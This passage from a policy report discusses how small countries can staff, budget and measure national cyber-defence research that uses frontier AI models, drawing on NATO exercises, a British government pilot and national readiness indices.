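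A contractor recruits and retains the specialists so the state doesn't have to, and a good firm has probably tested similar systems for other clients. But its failures are harder for the state to see. The firm may send its best people to win the contract and junior staff to do the work. If it also sells security products, it may recommend its own. And when the contract ends, the firm's employees take their knowledge of the register's weaknesses with them. The state still needs somebody who can understand the findings, question the price and notice if a test left out the part of the system that matters.

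### Training together at Crossed Swords

Countries can train together without sharing their secrets. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training body in Tallinn, runs an annual exercise, Crossed Swords. The 2026 exercise, held from 2 to 6 November, had more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). That is an average of about six people per country, roughly the size of a small research team.

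The exercise includes attack as well as defence. Dall and Hladky, two of its organisers, say in their slides, *Exercise Crossed Swords*, that it trains commanders to manage cyber operations and specialists to carry them out. A researcher who has attacked a simulated network under time pressure will probably be better at judging which flaws an intruder would use. The training for commanders is less relevant to a country with no offensive unit.

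This year's exercise had a new part in which participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations. They used OpenAI's Daybreak models and worked alongside the agents, with an emphasis on human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026). A small team would have trouble arranging this at home because it requires a realistic network, access to a restricted model and experienced opponents, all in the same week.

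Most public information about the AI training comes from OpenAI, which supplied the models, and it doesn't include results, so it is unclear whether participants found more flaws or managed their agents better afterwards. A country that sends people could measure this by giving them the same test, on a copy of an old system, before and after the exercise. It should also have them repeat the work with its fallback model, or they may learn to work only with a service that a foreign government can cut off.

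Some small countries don't take part even when they are invited. NATO's other large exercise in Tallinn, Cyber Coalition, had over 1,300 participants in 2025, most of them remote. Greece, Luxembourg and Montenegro were the only NATO members that did not take part, according to the defence publication Janes. Luxembourg and Montenegro are among the smallest members, so they may have had no staff to spare, but Greece's absence shows that size is not the only reason.

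A joint team is one way round this. Ukraine, Romania and Moldova formed one in 2026 for Locked Shields, another of the Tallinn centre's exercises, according to *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026). Moldova could so take part without filling every role, and train with people who have dealt with Russian attacks for years.

Exercises are also becoming more realistic. In earlier years, Cyber Coalition's participants defended invented states. In the 2026 exercise, more than 1,800 participants practised responding to attacks on digital systems in their own countries, according to InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026). This is better practice for a small country, but it requires somebody to describe those systems accurately to the organisers and decide how much to reveal.

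### What a country can share or buy

The central claim assumes that a country cannot rely entirely on bought or borrowed help to choose what to examine, check the findings and get repairs made. The five arrangements let us test this assumption for each task.

| Task | Who else can do it | What the country must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Run the models and computers | A shared body or a contractor | Control over where its code goes |
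| Examine widely used software | Vendors, institutes abroad, volunteers | Knowledge of which versions it runs |
| Write exploits to confirm flaws | A contractor or a shared body | Permission to test, and someone to check a sample |
| Decide which systems to examine first | Outsiders can advise | The decision |
| Check who may see which records | A contractor, with help | Someone who knows the law and how offices work |
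| Order a repair or a shutdown | Nobody | Legal authority and an official on duty |
| Clean up after an intrusion | An ally, reservists or a contractor | Someone who knows which services must return first |

A small country needs to do only a fairly small share of its cyber defence research itself. Outside organisations can do most of the technical work. The rest depends mainly on authority and local knowledge, which no foreign laboratory can supply.

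Checking a contractor's work also takes less time than doing it. Suppose a firm delivers 200 confirmed findings a year and the government repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, at six hours each. That takes 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. If the firm had invented or exaggerated a quarter of its findings, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of the bad ones. Repeating findings doesn't show which flaws the firm overlooked, so the government should also plant a few known flaws in the test copy.

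Two or three people could probably do this checking, negotiate permission to test, and follow up on repairs. With only one person, the work would stop whenever they took a holiday. The staff need enough seniority to tell a ministry that its system is unsafe, and a written right to take the matter to the head of government if the ministry does nothing.

A country with very few specialists, such as Vanuatu, could reasonably stop there and get the rest from a regional body, an ally or a contractor. A country that can keep five or ten specialists should also examine its own register, because that is the system outsiders would need the most help to understand and the one where the government takes the greatest risk by showing them the code. A shared institute is better suited to examining hospital systems and other products that several countries use.

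Officials who supervise contractors but never look for flaws themselves gradually lose the ability to judge the contractors' work, and good specialists rarely want a job that consists of managing contracts. The two or three officials should therefore do at least one full examination a year themselves, even if a contractor could do it faster.

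## Setting a budget and checking that it works

Even the smallest country needs two or three officials, and many security experts would rather spend the money for them on patching and safer logins. In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the head of Britain's NCSC and five counterparts write that success will come from "getting the basics right", not from having the most tools. They ask leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten logins and rehearse for incidents, and they admit that none of this is new.

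### The case for basic security first

In April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote in *AI cyber threats* that most successful attacks exploit "simple weaknesses: outdated software, weak passwords, missing backups", and that the usual precautions also protect against attackers who use AI. They add that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security, are much less likely to suffer a damaging incident. Well-run organisations are probably also more likely to apply for the certificate, so it may not explain all of the difference. But there seems to be no comparable figure for national research into flaws.

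Woodward and Rogoyski write that for a state short of money, a pound spent on the basic security of essential services "almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on model training". No small country should be training a frontier model anyway, so this comparison leaves open whether looking for flaws is worth the money. Their claim that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound" is harder to answer. Since they wrote that in August, OpenAI's models have broken into AISI's hardened test network, although missing patches and a badly configured router helped them. The claim probably still holds for most attackers, but it looks less certain for those with the best models.

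A common argument for research is that it shows which basic security measures matter locally. The best recent evidence comes from a British pilot. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to look for flaws in code they had already published. One flaw they found was in old GitHub automation that supported an important digital service. An outsider could have posted a specially written comment to run their own program on the machine that processed the service's code, and perhaps to steal the access keys stored there. No vendor's patch would have fixed this, because the government had set up the automation itself.

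The NCSC does not treat the basics as sufficient either. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports the agency's view that patching alone won't solve every problem. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the agency says keeping pace with frontier AI will almost certainly be "critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come" (NCSC). Whether the basics are enough also depends on the attacker. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting essential infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believes about three-quarters had links to states. A state has the resources to look for flaws that nobody else knows about, even if it often has no need to.

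The reply fails where a country can learn the same thing more cheaply. A response team that records how each intruder got in, and scans for systems exposed to the internet, will soon know which town halls need a second login check, without anyone reading source code. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) advises organisations that want to reduce their exposure to start by listing their systems and working out which are reachable from the internet. It also warns that an organisation benefits from finding flaws with AI only if it can filter, rank and repair them.

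The reply also fails where operators already know what to do. Most British businesses had no policy of installing updates within two weeks, even though their government has published free advice for years. Those businesses need money, staff or a legal duty, which research does not provide.

Whether research does more good than basic protections depends on what a country has already done. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ministry has a 20% chance each year of a serious intrusion through a stolen login, and a 4% chance of one through an unknown flaw in its own software. Spending $300,000 on a second login check cuts the first risk to 5%, or five percentage points for every $100,000. Spending $1 million on research cuts the second risk to 2%, or 0.2 points for every $100,000. The ministry should start with logins. But if another $1 million spent on logins would only cut that risk from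 5% to 4%, spending the money on research would then reduce risk by twice as much.

A country should get basic security right on its most important systems, then start research on those systems. Waiting until every town hall installs patches on time would delay the research indefinitely.

### What a programme costs per resident

A population register for one million people needs roughly as much code as one for ten million, and takes about as long to examine. A $20 million yearly programme would cost $2 per person in a country of ten million, $20 in a country of one million and about $50 in Iceland.

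Large countries can fund a lot of cyber defence while spending little per resident. In April the British government announced a £90 million (about $121 million) package for cyber defence, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Even if Britain spent it all in one year, it would come to less than $2 per resident. A country of one million spending the same amount per resident would have about $1.75 million, enough for a small team and a few contracts.

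The damage a programme can prevent also grows with population. The 2022 attack on Costa Rica cost businesses an estimated $30 million a day, or $6 for each of the country's five million people. At that rate, a country of one million would lose $6 million a day and a country of ten million would lose $60 million. To pay for itself, a $20 million programme would have to prevent more than three days of such disruption every year in the smaller country, but only eight hours in the larger one. Some of the trade counted as lost in Costa Rica was only delayed, so the real thresholds are higher. A second login check would probably have kept the intruders out for far less than $20 million.

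Small countries can reduce the cost by sharing a programme. If five countries of one million people each split a $20 million programme, each resident pays $4. This works for software the countries have in common, but somebody still has to examine each country's register.

### Three budgets for a country of one million

The largest uncertainty is the cost of specialists. Switzerland's national centre expected an extra 800,000 francs a year to pay for four posts, or 200,000 francs each, but Swiss wages are among the highest in the world. The table assumes $120,000 a post, including training and office costs. At the Swiss rate, the middle budget's 15 posts would cost more than $3 million instead of $1.8 million.

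The estimated cost of using AI models is based on the British pilot, which spent £13,000 (about $17,500) in the month it ran. At that rate, a full year would cost about $210,000 for nine organisations. The estimate for fallback computers includes electricity and spreads the purchase price over four years. The other figures, including $200,000 for each outside test, are assumptions that a government should replace with quotes from suppliers.

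| Yearly spending ($ million) | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts (4, 15 and 30) | 0.48 | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| Inventory, logins and patching at essential services | 0.60 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Outside tests (2, 6 and 15) | 0.40 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Repairing or isolating systems | 0.30 | 2.20 | 7.00 |
| Replacing old systems | 0 | 0.80 | 21.00 |
| Test copies of essential systems | 0.07 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
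| Use of AI models | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fallback computers | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Exercises and training | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| **Total** | **2.00** | **10.00** | **50.00** |

Model use is a small part of every budget. The pilot produced 407 findings, each costing about $43 in model use. The British government published no staff costs, but if a specialist earning the table's rate took six hours to check a finding, the check would cost about $450, or about ten times the cost of model use.

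With $2 million, the country should first pay for an inventory of its essential systems and a second login check for everyone who administers them. It can then pay a contractor to test the population register and the main hospital system, while its four specialists check a sample of the results, follow up on repairs and examine one system a year themselves. It should share training with its neighbours and ask whether one of them would lend it computing time in an emergency. It has to leave out its own fallback computers, and it should also leave out work on browsers and other products that large vendors already search for flaws.

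With $10 million, the country should first hire enough people to examine the register. Perhaps ten of the 15 would look for flaws and five would work with operators on repairs. Repairs get more money than the outside tests because findings tend to pile up waiting to be fixed. The country and four neighbours can share fallback computers at two sites and a specialist in water-plant controllers, whom none of them could keep busy alone. The country should not pay for its own computing site or a language model adapted to national needs, since neither would find many more flaws in the register.

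With $50 million, the country would run out of specialists before it ran out of money. Thirty posts is one for every 33,000 residents, equivalent to about 2,100 in Britain. If the government hired many more people, it would probably take them from the banks, hospitals and telecom companies it wants to protect. Most of the extra money therefore goes to replacing systems that are too old to patch. The country could now afford its own fallback site, but it should still share rare specialists, and it should not try to train a frontier model, which would cost far more than $50 million.

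Posts, tests, test copies, models and fallback computers make up half of the small budget, 42% of the middle one and 20% of the large one. A country of this size probably cannot usefully spend much more than $10 million a year on research. If parliament cuts the budget mid-year, the team should keep the money for repairs and stop looking for new flaws.

### Measuring whether it works

The number of flaws the team finds can rise because the team has improved or because the software has got worse. Officials may still want to publish it, because it is easy to collect and usually rises. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the team finds 40 of them, then finds 80 the next year. The team may have improved and found 80 of the same 100, which leaves 20 in place. Or a careless contractor may have doubled the number of flaws to 200 while the team still found 40%, which leaves 120. The British pilot's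 407 findings are an imperfect measure too, since some were weaknesses that the departments already knew about and had dealt with in other ways.

Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If the national team finds 40 flaws, a contractor finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. Together they have found 58, so about 42 are left. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but two teams with similar AI models will tend to find the same easy flaws. If that raised the number on both lists to 24, the formula would give a total of only 50, which is probably far too low.

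The share of essential systems examined in the past year is a better measure of the country's protection. If the team has examined 20 of the 25 systems on its list, coverage is 80%. But if the list leaves out 15 others, true coverage is 50%. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave?* makes the same point about updates: "You cannot patch systems that you do not know exist." A team can also raise its coverage by choosing easy systems or counting an afternoon's scan as an examination. It should publish the hours it spent on each system, or at least report them to the minister, and have somebody outside the team check its list of systems.

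The number of days from a report to an installed repair shows whether operators act on the team's findings. An average that includes only finished repairs leaves out the worst cases. Suppose operators repair eight flaws in ten days each and leave two open for 200 days. The average for finished repairs is ten days, but including the two open flaws at 200 days each raises it to 48. The team should therefore also report the age of its oldest open flaws. It should count from the day it confirms a flaw, because otherwise it could improve the figure by delaying its reports. It should list systems that operators have safely isolated separately, because they are still unrepaired but less urgent.

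A high share of confirmed findings means the team isn't wasting maintainers' time, but it can also mean the team is too cautious. If one team reports 20 suspected flaws and 19 are real, its share is 95%. If another reports 100 and 60 are real, its share is only 60%, but it has found three times as many real flaws. Planting known flaws, as in the drill with the fallback model, would show what each team misses.

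Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to list the withdrawal of a foreign model in their national risk registers and in the terms on which they buy services. An entry in a register is easy to write, so a government should also measure how much work the team gets done in its practice weeks on the fallback. If the team normally confirms 20 findings a week and confirms 12 in a practice week, it keeps 60% of its output. This figure will be too high if the team chooses a quiet week and prepares for it, or if only the model is switched off while the team's records stay on the same supplier's servers. Somebody outside the team should choose the date and decide what to disconnect.

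None of these measures shows whether the country suffers less harm. A small country has too few serious incidents for a yearly count to be a reliable test. Suppose it averages two a year and they occur independently. Even if nothing changes, there is a 41% chance that the next year will bring one or none, and the minister may wrongly credit the programme for the drop. Over five years the country would expect ten incidents, and the chance of five or fewer would be only 7%. Five similar countries that pooled their records could get the same amount of evidence in one year.

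Comparing organisations within a country is quicker but easier to get wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski cite IBM's 2024 finding that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. IBM sells such products, and organisations that can afford them are probably better run in other ways. A government could avoid this problem by choosing at random which organisations to help. If it has 40 municipalities to help and money for 20 this year, it can draw the 20 by lot, then hire testers to attack all 40 and compare how far they get. It could also improve logins and patching for half of the chosen municipalities and examine the software of the other half. This would give local evidence on whether basic security or research buys more protection.

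### What national indices measure

Governments already fill in several surveys of their cyber readiness, and a good score may reassure a parliament that the money is well spent. The most relevant is *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026) from GCSCC, a research centre at Oxford University. The centre worked with more than 200 experts over two years to develop its 59 indicators, which cover ten areas, from strategy and law to education and defence. Only two indicators concern research. The first is whether research into protecting AI systems and countering AI-aided attacks "is being undertaken in the nation", and the second uses the same wording for research into AI tools for defence. A country with one doctoral student working on such tools could therefore score as well on the second indicator as a country with 50 skilled researchers.

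Other indicators, closer to the practical work, cover whether the national system for preventing and handling incidents has enough resources and whether response teams have considered using AI tools. A team may have considered a tool without being able to use it. GCSCC's *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* describes the pilot version as a two-day workshop with government, companies, regulators, universities and civil society, followed by a summary of strengths and gaps. The centre held the first trial in Mongolia in February 2025 and the second in Cyprus, which has about a million people in the area its government controls. For a country of that size, the workshop is probably most useful for bringing the right officials together.

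The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) describes it as an assessment of countries' commitment to cybersecurity through law, technology, organisation, training and cooperation. Each government answers a questionnaire and supplies evidence, which ITU staff check. The 2024 edition placed 46 countries in the highest of five tiers, according to IT-Online. DIGIT reports that 127 countries in that edition said they had some kind of cybersecurity research and development, so having it is weak evidence that a country can find a flaw in its tax system.

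The index is also slow to reflect changes. ITU is collecting answers for the sixth edition between August and December 2026 and tentatively plans to publish it in late 2027. If a country set up a research team in spring 2027, it would be too late to count in that edition.

Indices can also disagree about the same country. The National Cyber Security Index's *Albania* (2026) ranks Albania first in the world, with a score of 98.33%, while the ITU places it in the second tier. Government officials supplied the data for the August update behind the first-place ranking. Both results may be accurate measures of different things, but a minister could easily quote whichever is more flattering.

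*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, grouping indicators by how vulnerable a society is, how well it copes immediately after a shock and how well it adapts over time. For cyber risks, it suggests counting security professionals, measuring how quickly people install patches, and recording whether governments and essential services use AI to find and deal with flaws at scale. The last of these comes closer to measuring research ability than the two research indicators in Oxford's metric, but it covers the use of tools, not the quality of the results.

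When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they had no figure for patching. They used the number of software developers on GitHub, 1.8 million, as a stand-in for the number of security professionals, although most developers don't work in security. They did not attempt an overall score. They found the results hard to interpret because they had no standard of adequate resilience or figures for other countries.

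The trial also shows that a country can rank highly without following good security practice. Australia was in ITU's top tier, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an average of about 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australian companies may be more attractive targets or better at noticing attacks, so the higher rate doesn't prove that the index is wrong, and a simple comparison of ranks and incidents would be hard to interpret.

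There seems to be no published evidence that a better result on any of these four measures predicts fewer or milder incidents. Oxford's metric is too new for such a test, and Gandhi and colleagues call their framework a preliminary input to wider assessments. A small country could still use the indices to find missing laws or training, and set its budget using its own figures on coverage and repair times. It could also try to improve the ITU's questionnaire, since every member state may nominate experts to advise on it. Useful additions would be questions on how many essential systems were tested in the past year and how many of the serious flaws found are still open.
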